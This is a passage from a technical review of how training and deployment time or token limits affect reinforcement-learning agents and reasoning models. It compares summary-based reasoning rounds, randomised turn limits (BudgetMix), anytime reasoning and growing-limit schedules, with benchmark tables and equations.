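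However, Setlur and colleagues mention that the developers of that starting model, a Qwen3 model, had already used outputs of up to 32,000 tokens in the later stages of training. So e3 shows that training with a well-chosen limit of 16,000 tokens can preserve and improve a model's use of 32,000, but not that a model could learn to use 32,000 tokens without ever having produced answers that long.

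### Reasoning in segments of the trained length

Reasoning Cache, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, takes a different approach. It doesn't try to make the model write longer answers, and instead has it work in rounds:

1. The model receives the problem and a summary of its earlier work, which is empty in the first round. It reasons for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. The model reads this reasoning along with the old summary, and writes a new summary of at most 2,048 tokens. Usually this comes to one or two paragraphs.
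3. The program that runs the model discards the reasoning and keeps the new summary.
4. The next round begins with the problem and the new summary.

The final answer comes from the last round. Twelve rounds allow about 192,000 tokens of reasoning in total and 32 rounds allow 512,000, but the model never reasons for more than 16,000 tokens at a time.

Both failures then matter much less. If the model stops near its trained length, the program starts another round. Because each round starts from a short text, the model doesn't have to continue from one far longer than those it trained on. Restarting is safe here because a bad round of reasoning, unlike the Last Moment agent's jump, leaves behind only a bad summary, which the next round can check and reject. Wu and colleagues classified what the model did with its summaries and found that it most often checked the earlier work.

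The method works to some extent without further training, but the researchers also trained the model to reason from summaries. For each problem, they ran three rounds, picked two of the summaries, and made eight new attempts from each. Each attempt earned a reward only if its own answer was correct, and none could exceed 16,000 tokens. The trained model still finished almost 99% of its answers within that length, so it hadn't learned to write longer ones.

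The main result is a rise on HMMT 2025 from 40% to nearly 70%, with 512,000 tokens. The 40% matches the score of the original model answering in a single stretch, so the rise combines several changes:

| Model | Method | Tokens allowed | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Single answer | 16,000 | 39.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Single answer | 32,000 | 48.3% |
| Original | Rounds with summaries | 192,000 | 56.7% |
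| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Rounds with summaries | 192,000 | 60.2% |
| Trained on summaries | Rounds with summaries | 192,000 | 66.3% |
| Trained on summaries | Rounds with summaries | 512,000 | Nearly 70% |

More than half of the rise came from working in rounds, with no new training. Training on summaries added almost 10 points at the same budget. The last 320,000 tokens added less than 4 points, or about one problem out of 30.

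Working in rounds doesn't completely remove the mismatch, because a summary from round 12 may look unlike any from round 3. To give the model practice with late summaries, Wu and colleagues stored summaries during a second stage of training and started new rounds from them. Each pass through the problems could then extend the longest chain by three rounds. On AIME 2025, this stage added 2.7 points at 16,000 tokens and 9.4 points at 192,000. Without the stored summaries, it added about 4 points at 192,000.

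Training on late rounds evidently matters. It also makes the extrapolation smaller than the ratio of 512,000 to 16,000 suggests, because even in the first stage of training, some attempts started from a summary of up to 48,000 tokens of earlier reasoning.

It is unclear whether the method works because of the bounded length. Wu and colleagues also tried passing on the whole previous answer instead of a summary. The untrained model scored 50.0% or 46.7% with whole answers, depending on its instructions, and 56.7% with summaries. Their explanation predicts this result, because whole answers push the input past the trained length. But whole answers also contain more clutter, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

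Having more chances to guess doesn't fully explain the gain. The original model had failed a set of problems in 256 separate attempts. With 16 attempts of up to 256,000 tokens each, it solved 20% of them, and the trained model solved nearly 35%.

Wu and colleagues expect the method to do badly on problems that require a long search, because a list of everything the model has tried doesn't fit into two paragraphs. Since each round earns reward only for its own answer, training also gives the model no incentive to use a round for groundwork that would help in later rounds.

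### When an agent has fewer turns than in training

If someone tightens an agent's limit, it may run out of turns before its approach has paid off. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured this with a quantity called Pass@(K,T), the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds within $T$ turns:

$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = \Pr\left[\text{some } i \le K \text{ has } R\big(\tau^{(i)}_{\le T}\big) = 1\right]$$

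Here $\tau^{(i)}_{\le T}$ is the record of attempt $i$ up to turn $T$. A larger $K$ gives the agent more fresh attempts, and a larger $T$ gives it more turns in each one.

They trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and compared them with the untrained versions on four benchmarks:

- *FrozenLake*: the agent crosses a grid to a goal and has to avoid holes (70 turns).
- *DeepCoder-MT*: the agent submits a program, sees which tests fail, and revises it (10 turns).
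- *BFCL*: the agent completes a task through a series of calls to software tools (24 turns).
- *InterCode-SQL*: the agent writes database queries and sees the results (10 turns).

Training always used the full limit. The table shows how many percentage points GRPO added to the success rate when the agents had eight attempts and different shares of the full limit:

| Benchmark and model | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
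|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4B | −1.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 | +10.8 |
| FrozenLake, 8B | −2.1 | +9.3 | +15.8 | +19.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 4B | −4.8 | +4.5 | +8.7 | +10.7 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 8B | −11.3 | +2.9 | +6.2 | +9.7 |
| BFCL, 4B | −0.5 | +2.0 | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| BFCL, 8B | −1.0 | +4.3 | +9.6 | +7.2 |
| InterCode-SQL, 4B | 0.0 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +12.5 |
| InterCode-SQL, 8B | −2.8 | +5.6 | +8.1 | +8.6 |

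With half the turns, training still helped in every case, though less than with the full number. With a quarter of the turns, it never helped, and on DeepCoder-MT the trained 8B model did much worse than the untrained one. The small losses on BFCL mean little, because both versions succeeded less than 5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues saw the same shrinking advantage with two models from other families and on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

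Before every action, in both training and the tests, the prompt gave the agents the correct turn limit and number of turns left. But an agent trained with 10 turns had never begun a task with only two left, just as the walker trained for a thousand steps had never started with only 200 left.

Training with GRPO also did not reward the agents for finishing sooner, since a program that passed on turn 10 received the same reward as one that passed on turn 2. PPO, unlike GRPO, estimates values, and in the versions trained with it, Zhu and colleagues set the value after the last allowed turn to zero, which is correct only if the deployed agent has the same turn limit.

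### What changed in the individual steps

To see where the gains came from, Zhu and colleagues placed the 4B model in the same situations before and after GRPO training and sampled 16 actions from each version. Half the situations came from the untrained model's runs and half from the trained model's. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored each program by the share of tests it passed.

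They repeated the comparison just after an error. For FrozenLake, they inserted a random move that took the agent farther from the goal, and for DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model damage the program.

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose the better step, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model chose the better step, after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
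| Trained model went on to succeed after an error | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Untrained model went on to succeed after an error | 38.6% | 22.9% |

The trained model also did relatively worse early in a run and relatively better late. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for a whole run rose by 0.331 during training, while the average score for a single step fell by 0.097.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training mainly improved the agents' ability to recover from errors and keep going. Recovery takes turns, so the benefit disappears when there are few of them. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Let the untrained agent succeed on its first try with probability 0.20 and on each later try with probability 0.05, and let the trained agent do so with probabilities 0.15 and 0.10. If $a$ is the first probability and $r$ the second, the chance of success within $T$ turns is

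$$1 - (1-a)(1-r)^{T-1}$$

The untrained agent leads 20% to 15% at one turn and 24.0% to 23.5% at two. The trained agent leads 31% to 28% by turn 3 and 67% to 50% by turn 10. A worse first try and better later tries are therefore enough to reproduce the pattern in the table.

### How well the recovery explanation holds up

Some tasks become impossible under a very tight limit, but that doesn't explain why training stopped helping, because the agents could still have improved a lot at every limit. Zhu and colleagues used the shortest path to work out how many FrozenLake grids a perfect player could finish in time, and did the same for BFCL tasks using the annotated sequence of correct calls. On the two programming benchmarks, a single good submission is enough in principle.

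*GiGPO*, a different training algorithm, provides a better test of the explanation that weak early steps cause the loss. It compares attempts that pass through the same state, so it can give credit to individual steps. In FrozenLake, where attempts often revisit the same cells, it improved the model's steps both in general and after errors. With a quarter of the turns, the GiGPO-trained 4B model succeeded 38.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the untrained model. On DeepCoder-MT, where states rarely recur, GiGPO didn't consistently improve the steps, and the 4B model remained 5.2 points behind the untrained one. These results fit the explanation. The 8B model fits it less well, since GiGPO put it only 0.6 points ahead of the untrained model in FrozenLake.

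The recovery result also looks real, at least in FrozenLake. The best move from a cell hardly depends on how the agent got there, so a perfect player would ignore the earlier mistake. If the trained model does relatively better after a mistake, that is probably because a bad move in the history misleads the untrained model more easily. On BFCL, Zhu and colleagues checked 191 failed tool calls from the models' own runs. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them on its next action, and the untrained model corrected 27.2%.

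The claim that ordinary steps got worse is harder to assess, because both scores may penalise sensible choices. A programmer with nine submissions left might submit an incomplete program to find out which tests fail, but the DeepCoder-MT score counts that as a bad step. In FrozenLake, the score is calculated as if the agent will play perfectly later, so a longer route that stays away from the holes scores lower, even though it could be the right choice for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. If so, the trained model made good choices for a long run, but the test stopped the run early.

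The main comparison of turn limits is also hard to interpret because it allows eight attempts. If training made an agent's attempts more alike, the agent could fall behind with eight attempts even if it were ahead with one. This didn't happen with the full turn limit, where the trained models stayed ahead with up to 128 attempts. Comparing single attempts under tight limits would show whether it happens there.

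Zhu and colleagues also support their account by comparing probabilities. The trained model's successful runs were far more probable under the trained policy than under the untrained one, and the gap widened with every turn, although the individual actions were fairly ordinary for the untrained model. They suggest that training teaches the model to combine familiar actions into reliable long sequences. However, a policy's own runs are always more probable, on average, under that policy than under a different one, and these differences add up over a run. Any training that changed the model's behaviour would therefore produce such a gap, whether or not it improved performance.

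The single generous limit seems to be the specific cause of the pattern, because their alternative, BudgetMix, changes only the training limits and avoids the decline in step quality. The title of their paper attributes the pattern more broadly to multi-turn reinforcement learning.

### Stated limits and enforced limits

An agent can also overrun a limit that it knows about. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2.6 to 5.6 million items to label, such as product listings, with a budget of 5 million tokens and 10 hours. That was far too little to read every item with a large language model, so an agent had to build a less demanding method, for instance by training a small model. The agents were told that the run would stop when either budget ran out, and they could check what was left at any time.

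Of 60 runs with ten models, 21 hit the token limit, and eight of those ended without the required output file. In one run, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol wrote that it should monitor its token budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of examples one at a time, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but did not enforce it. The table shows three of the largest changes and one small one. Each score is a model's average over two runs, with the new runs replacing those that had hit the limit.

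| Model and task | Limit enforced | Limit only stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, matching products to searches | 0.198 | 0.272 |

On the detection task, a missing file scores 0.500, the same as uninformative answers, so much of GPT 5.6 Sol's improvement there may come just from submitting a file. The enforced limit had cut off plans before they produced results, including some good ones. With the extra room, Opus 5 even did better than when it had judged documents one by one.

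These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated only the runs that had hit the limit, and a second try at an unlucky run will often go better even under the same limit. Repeating those runs with the limit still enforced would show how much of the improvement was luck. The companies that built most of these models don't publish their training limits, so it is also unclear how these budgets compare with the ones used in training. The experiment therefore shows how agents handle a budget, but not whether a horizon mismatch caused their mistakes.

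Extra room didn't fix most of the weak results. In the original experiment, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved when it answered items individually, and 47 still did after the reruns. Many agents had stopped by choice. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of 2.6 million items, saw a preview of 49 lines, labelled those 49, and declared the task complete with about 4.95 million tokens left. It had misread the file, though the result looks like premature stopping. Knowing when an agent stopped isn't enough to tell whether it had learned to stop there.

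### Agents underestimate the work they have left

Knowing how much budget is left only helps an agent that can tell how much it will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this with five leading models on four tasks: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require several searches, repairs to real software, and the management of a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs, then replayed each one up to a certain turn and asked the same model how much more the run would cost. The model could give a range or declare that success was no longer possible. (They call the quantity "remaining budget", but it means what the run will still spend, not the unspent part of an allowance.)

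In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the cost more often than they overestimated it. Even in runs that succeeded, the range a model gave contained the true cost at most about half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, 50.2% in the warehouse simulation, and Qwen3-235B's ranges never contained the true cost on the search questions. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at judging whether a run would succeed.

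The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions only became pessimistic in the last fifth of the run. An agent with this bias would start work it can't finish, even with an accurate clock in its prompt. This bias could explain the script that used up GPT 5.6 Sol's budget, although Lin and colleagues tested an older GPT model.

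A model's warnings that it will fail can help reduce token use even if they are imperfect. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping each run as soon as the model declared success impossible. Depending on the model, this would cut the tokens used in failed runs by 28% to 64% and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training helps with some of this. Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right only 25.5% of the time about whether a box-pushing run would succeed. After training on examples with the right judgement, it was right about 90% of the time. Cost estimates improved less. With further reinforcement learning, the ranges it predicted contained the true cost in 47% of cases, up from 10.5%. When Lin and colleagues trained small models to estimate costs on one task and tested them on another, the models earned only 17% to 36% as much reward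 as on the first.

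## Training with varied time limits

Trainers can vary the time limit in three ways. They can draw it at random and show it to the agent, which should teach the agent to fit its plan to the time available. They can also draw it at random but hide it, which should teach the agent to have a useful result ready whenever the run stops. Or they can raise it on a schedule, so that the agent learns short tasks before long ones.

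These designs lead to different policies in Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem. With limits from 1 to 10 steps, all equally likely, an agent that sees the limit earns a reward of 1 every time, while one that doesn't averages at most 0.1. If the limit instead rises from 5 steps to 10 halfway through training, the agent spends the second half practising 10-step runs and learns to jump on step 10, as it would have without the schedule.

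### Policies that see the time limit

Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, train agents to reach a goal within a stated number of steps. Their motivating example is a mouse that has to get past a cat. The direct route is quick but risky and a detour is slow but safe, so the right route depends on how much time the mouse has. Their network estimates $C^*(s,a,g,h)$, the probability of reaching goal $g$ within $h$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. While the agent is not yet at the goal and has at least one step left,

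$$C^*(s,a,g,h) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} C^*(s',a',g,h-1)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The value is 1 at the goal and 0 if time runs out anywhere else.

A tight time limit can make the difference in value between good and bad actions larger. Suppose one action leads to the goal in 5 steps and another in 7. An ordinary value function with a discount factor of 0.99 gives them values of $0.99^5 = 0.951$ and $0.99^7 = 0.932$, so an error of 0.01 in each estimate can reverse their order. With a limit of 5 steps, their success probabilities are 1 and 0. With a limit of 7 steps or more, both actions succeed, so the policy has no reason to prefer the shorter route.

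A policy that takes a time horizon as input still needs one when the task has no deadline. Naderian and colleagues choose the smallest horizon whose estimated success rate is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best rate at any candidate horizon. If the estimates are 60% for 10 steps, 88% for 20 and 95% for 40, then $\alpha = 0.9$ sets a threshold of 85.5% and selects 20 steps, while $\alpha = 0.6$ selects 10. The policy repeats this choice in every state, so the horizon doesn't have to shrink with each step.

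Extra time never lowers an optimal policy's chance of success, because with $h+1$ steps it can follow its $h$-step plan and ignore the extra step. A learned policy has no such guarantee. Even if it sees its time limit, it can do worse with more time, including at limits that occurred in training. It could, for instance, avoid the goal whenever $h$ is large. Naderian and colleagues tried to build the guarantee into the network's structure, but performance got worse.

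Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Models*, show how an agent can learn about long horizons without many long episodes. Their network $Q(s,a,g,\tau)$ estimates how close the agent will end up to a goal $g$ if $\tau$ steps remain after the current one. Suppose the agent once took action $a$ in state $s$ and arrived in $s'$. The algorithm can attach any goal and any $\tau$ to that one recorded step. With $D$ as the distance between two states, the learning target is:

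- $y = -D(s',g)$ if $\tau = 0$;
- $y = \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g,\tau-1)$ otherwise.

A single recorded step can therefore help train the network for every horizon. The estimate for 50 steps depends on the one for 49, and so on down to zero, so errors can build up. The recorded steps must also cover the states that a 50-step journey would pass through.

This method counts only the distance to the goal at the end, so a robot could reach its goal at full speed and overshoot it a moment later. This end-of-episode behaviour is correct if the clock is accurate. Naderian and colleagues add that the method works poorly with sparse rewards and doesn't let the user trade speed for reliability.

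Both methods beat earlier ones in their authors' experiments, but they differ from those methods in several ways at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of showing the agent its time limit. Neither method constrains the network's output at horizons longer than any in training.

### A learning rule that sees how long training will last

Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, do isolate it, but for a different kind of horizon, the total number of steps for which an agent will train rather than the length of one episode. They study a neural network that serves as a learning rule. It uses an agent's recent experience to determine how to update the agent's policy. The rule is learned from many agents with training runs of different lengths, so it is in the same position as a policy trained with a randomised time limit.

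They compared two versions of the rule. One received two extra inputs, the fraction of training already completed, $n/N$, and the logarithm of the total training length, $\log N$. They trained both with evolution strategies, a method that tries random variations of the rule and moves towards those that produce better agents at the end of a full training run. They then used each rule to train new agents for a range of training lengths, on gridworlds they had not used to train either rule.

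The rule that received the horizon as an input produced better final policies at every length. On one task with sparse rewards, it reached the maximum score in an eighth of the steps the other rule needed. On a task with dense rewards, it kept improving in long runs after the other rule had levelled off. Adding a conventional learning-rate schedule to the rule without the extra inputs made almost no difference.

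Agents with a long training run ahead of them kept exploring for longer. At any given step, they usually scored lower than agents whose training was about to end, but they overtook them later. Showing agents the limit therefore helps only to the extent that the limit is accurate. Stopping a run earlier than announced will usually produce a worse policy than announcing the shorter run from the start.

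The extra inputs also weren't enough by themselves. Jackson and colleagues trained another version with the same inputs by computing gradients through the agent's learning process. Memory constraints limit this method to a short window of updates, so it improves the rule's effect over the next few updates, not the whole run, and does little to reward using the extra inputs. The resulting rule did worse at every length, and its updates followed much the same schedule whatever the horizon.

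In a related experiment, Jackson and colleagues tested a rule far outside its trained range. The rule received only the fraction $n/N$ and was trained on a single simplified Atari game, in runs of 10 million steps. They then used it on simulated robots for 50 million steps. Across a wide range of games and robot tasks, it did significantly better than both PPO and the same kind of rule without a clock, although they ran only three random seeds.

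That success may depend on the rule changing gradually over time. It encourages exploration early on and slowly becomes more cautious, which still makes sense when stretched over five times as many steps. In the Last Moment problem, however, the jump must come on exactly one step, and a stretched clock puts it in the wrong place.

### BudgetMix and visible turn limits

The cleanest comparison between fixed and varied limits comes from Zhu and colleagues. They had found that language-model agents trained with one generous turn limit lose their advantage over the untrained model when the limit is tight. Their remedy, BudgetMix, draws a new limit for each problem, with equal probability, from

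$$\left\lceil \tfrac{k}{10}\, T_{\max} \right\rceil, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 10$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the full limit and the brackets mean rounding up. For the tool-use benchmark BFCL, with a maximum of 24 turns, the possible limits are 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20, 22 and 24. As in their other experiments, the agent sees the limit and the number of turns left in its prompt.

With GRPO, all 16 attempts at a problem shared the same limit. Otherwise, an attempt allowed 24 turns would have looked better than one allowed 3, even if it had made worse choices. With PPO, the network that estimates values also received the limit as an input.

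The table shows the success rates of the 8B model trained with GRPO, with eight attempts per problem. In each cell, the first number comes from training at the full limit and the second from BudgetMix. All other training settings were the same.

| Benchmark | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 31.9 → 40.8 | 58.8 → 65.1 | 68.5 → 72.9 | 78.0 → 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 31.5 → 45.5 | 54.5 → 59.8 | 60.8 → 64.6 | 66.5 → 66.8 |
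| BFCL | 3.8 → 10.5 | 27.5 → 33.0 | 39.0 → 43.2 | 45.0 → 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 27.0 → 33.1 | 40.5 → 46.5 | 45.7 → 50.4 | 49.4 → 50.4 |

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison across two model sizes, three training algorithms and the four benchmarks, giving 24 combinations. The average gain was 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters. With a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix beat the untrained model in all 24 combinations. Training at the full limit with GRPO had never done so.

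At the full limit, BudgetMix did better in 22 of the 24 combinations, even though only one problem in ten came with the full number of turns during training. The average gain over all 24 was 1.3 points, and the two losses were 0.2 and 0.3 points. Training probably also took less compute, as the average limit was a little over half of the maximum.

It is less clear that the agents learned to adjust to the limit, because BudgetMix also improved individual actions. On FrozenLake, the average quality of a single move ended up about 0.1 higher than under ordinary training. An agent that makes better early moves would gain most under tight limits and a little under loose ones, as in the table, even if it never used the limit stated in its prompt. One could test this by giving the agents a false limit and seeing whether their behaviour changes, or by training them with the same mixture of limits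 without stating the limit in the prompt.

Training with a random limit requires scoring only the final result. Zhu and colleagues also tried rewarding individual steps instead of varying the limit. On FrozenLake, where they could calculate the exact value of each move, this also made performance much less dependent on the number of turns. Most realistic tasks don't allow such calculations, and having GPT-5.6 Sol score each step didn't work consistently across tasks.

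### Reasoning that can stop at any point

A policy that is given its time limit resembles a contract algorithm. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains language models to be interruptible, with a method called AnytimeReasoner. A busy online service could then cut off its longest-running requests and still return usable answers.

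The objective is the expected score over a set of token budgets $b_1 < \dots < b_m$ that the model never sees:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{m} P_j\; r(x, z_{\le b_j})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $z_{\le b_j}$ is the first $b_j$ tokens of the model's reasoning, $r$ is the average score of the answers the model gives after reading those tokens, and $P_j$ is the probability of budget $b_j$. The main experiments used budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens.

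In training, the model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens. The program then cuts the text at each of the four points, adds an ellipsis and a marker that ends the reasoning, and has the model write four final answers of at most 128 tokens each. Because the model can't see the limit, its first 2,000 tokens would have been the same under any of the budgets, so the program can use the same reasoning for all four. This would fail if the limit were visible, because the model might then reason differently from the start.

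Suppose the model can give the right answer only after 5,000 tokens. Its scores at the four cutoffs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so with equal probabilities the attempt earns 0.5. An attempt that could give the right answer within 2,000 tokens would earn 1. The method also credits each token only with the scores at later cutoffs, so the last 2,000 tokens of the slower attempt receive 0.25, while earlier ones receive 0.5. Before updating the model, the algorithm subtracts a baseline. Early in an attempt, this baseline depends mainly on how other attempts at the same problem did, but later it depends more on this attempt's own scores at earlier cutoffs. As a result, reasoning that continues after the answer is clear gets little credit.

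Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, on about 40,000 maths problems. They compared ordinary GRPO with three versions of their method: one that rewarded reasoning only at 8,000 tokens, one that gave each token budget a probability proportional to its size, and one that gave all budgets equal probability. The table shows average accuracy over five maths benchmarks.

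| Training | At 8,000 tokens | Average over 32 budgets up to 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, full budget only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, proportional | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal | 52.5% | 46.0% |

The version that rewarded only full-length reasoning also beat GRPO at every budget. It achieved 1.9 points of the 3.0-point gain in the last column without sampling budgets for the reasoning. Sampling budgets with equal probability added the other 1.1 points, but the score at the full budget was 0.2 points lower, a difference small enough to be noise.

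The full-budget version still got some practice with varied limits. The method trains reasoning and answering separately, and all three versions practised answering after each of the four cutoffs. When Qi and colleagues added only this practice to GRPO, accuracy rose clearly, especially the average over budgets. The 1.9 points therefore come from both a better baseline and practice at answering from unfinished reasoning, and that practice is itself a benefit of varied limits.

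Another test added only the rewards at intermediate cutoffs to GRPO. Accuracy improved both at the full budget and on average, and the reasoning became shorter even when the model had all 8,000 tokens. Explicit penalties for length also shortened the reasoning, but they reduced accuracy and made training unstable. With a larger model of 7 billion parameters, AnytimeReasoner's advantage in average accuracy peaked at about 5 points, but its advantage at the full budget was less consistent.

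This approach relies on the program being able to force an answer after the cutoff. It suits maths problems because unfinished reasoning does no harm and an answer takes only a few tokens. But a coding agent that loses access halfway through a database change can't repair the damage with a 128-token summary. It would have to keep its work in a safe state throughout, which may slow it down, and AnytimeReasoner's results don't show by how much.

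### Limits that grow during training

A growing limit mainly addresses a different problem, that long runs are hard to learn from. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained language-model agents to answer questions by searching for information. With a limit of 10 turns, the agents improved quickly at first, but then training collapsed. With a limit of 5 turns, training was stable but performance levelled off. They argue that an agent without basic skills spends the extra turns on unproductive actions, while a permanently short limit leaves too little room to explore.

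Their method, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it by a set amount after every so many training steps. The 7B models trained with this schedule did somewhat better than those trained without it:

| Benchmark | Without schedule | ScalingInter-RL |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Deep Search (answering questions) | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 89.0% | 91.0% |
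| BabyAI (gridworld with instructions) | 92.2% | 96.7% |

The four improvements all point the same way, but they are small. The printed scores for the parts of WebArena imply a test of 50 tasks, so the difference there is two tasks. (The text of the paper claims an improvement of more than 10% on WebArena and gives 16% as the score without the schedule, but its table has 22%.)

A schedule also needs a final limit, and choosing it in advance is difficult. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, set the limit according to how many turns the agent's successful attempts take. They find the length $B$ that 90% of recent successes stay within, add 10 turns of headroom, and move the current limit $K$ a tenth of the way towards the result:

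$$K_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,K + 0.1\,(B + 10)$$

If the limit is 50 and 90% of successes take at most 18 turns, the next limit is 47.8. If $B$ stays at 18, the limit approaches 28. Unlike ScalingInter-RL's schedule, this one can also lower the limit.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with fixed limits and two growing schedules on BFCL and on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The table gives average success rates.

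| Training limit | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 turns | 21.5% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 turns | 31.1% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| Raised in jumps: 15, 20, 30, 50 | 37.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Raised steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |

Elastic Horizon did best in every column. In the middle of training on AppWorld, the 14B model also used 25% fewer tokens per step with Elastic Horizon than with ordinary GRPO. The growing schedules were less reliable. On BFCL, raising the limit in jumps gave the 7B model a lower score than either fixed limit.

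Elastic Horizon's advantage over a well-chosen fixed limit is less certain. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B model on AppWorld with a range of fixed limits. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30, then stayed near that level up to 60 turns. But their main comparison, which appears to use the same measure, lists 49.2% for a fixed limit of 50 turns and 56.9% for Elastic Horizon. If 60% is the right figure for the fixed limit, Elastic Horizon has no advantage on this measure.

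A limit that is too low can also stay too low, because the method adjusts it using only successes, and no success can be longer than the current limit. For example, if easy tasks take 5 turns, hard ones take 40 and the limit starts at 15, all successes take 5 turns, so the target stays at 15 and the agent never completes a hard task. Starting at 50 doesn't help if only 5% of successes come from hard tasks. The target is again 15, and after four updates the limit has fallen to 38, too low for any hard task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using one limit for all tasks can leave the hard ones short of turns.

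None of these schedules can replace a randomised limit. At each stage, the limit is fixed or changes slowly, so the agent can still use the number of elapsed turns to predict when the run will end. The last stage also has the most influence on the final policy, and it doesn't reward the agent for remembering how to act under an earlier, shorter limit. Zhang and colleagues report one score per model on each benchmark, not one for each limit, so their comparison shows which schedule trains the best agent but not whether that agent can cope with a different limit. The model that Setlur and colleagues trained with a growing limit did extrapolate, but its developers had already trained it on longer outputs.

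### What varied limits cost

With random limits, an agent gets less practice late in a run. If limits from 1 to 10 turns are equally likely and the agent always uses all its turns, ten runs contain 55 turns on average, including one tenth turn. Ten runs at the full limit contain 100 turns, including ten tenth turns. The agent with random limits therefore needs 5.5 times as many turns to get the same practice on the tenth turn. Pong and colleagues avoid this shortage by reusing recorded steps, and Qi and colleagues by always generating the full reasoning and cutting it afterwards. Zhu and colleagues did neither, yet saw almost no loss in performance at the full limit. Their agents were language models that could already do part of each task, so an agent that starts from nothing may need the missing practice more.

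Random limits also make rewards noisier. Suppose a policy succeeds 30% of the time under a short limit and 70% under a long one. If half of a group of attempts has each limit, the group's average is 50%, so attempts with the long limit score an average of 20 points above it because of the limit alone. This effect cancels out over many groups because the agent's actions don't influence which limit it gets, but the noise slows learning. Giving every attempt in a group the same limit removes this source of noise.

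Very short limits can waste training for a different reason. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, they have the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. This must have happened often on BFCL, because the untrained 4B model solved only 3% of the tasks with a quarter of the turns, even with eight attempts, and BudgetMix set limits as low as a tenth of the turns.

The trainer also has to choose a distribution of time limits, and that choice can determine which of two policies scores higher. For example, one policy might solve 40% of problems within 2,000 tokens and no more after that, while another solves none within 6,000 tokens but 60% within 8,000. If AnytimeReasoner's four budgets are equally likely, the first policy averages 40% and the second 15%. Training would favour the first, although the second is much better for a user who can wait for 8,000 tokens.

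Qi and colleagues prove a relation between the two goals. If the model answers at least as well after more reasoning, then

$$J \;\le\; J_{\text{full}} \;\le\; \frac{J}{P_m}$$

where $J_{\text{full}}$ is the score with the full budget and $P_m$ is the probability of that budget. Raising $J$ therefore raises the minimum possible score at the full budget, but the actual score can still fall, as it would in a switch from the second policy to the first. The upper bound is loose. With four equally likely budgets, a $J$ of 46% is compatible with any full-budget score from 46% to 100%.

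The choice mattered much less in their experiments than in this example. Moving from full-budget rewards to equal probabilities changed the full-budget score by 0.2 points and the average by 1.1. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026) object in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* that a fixed distribution does not adjust to the model's progress. They propose shifting it during training according to how many problems of each difficulty the model can solve.

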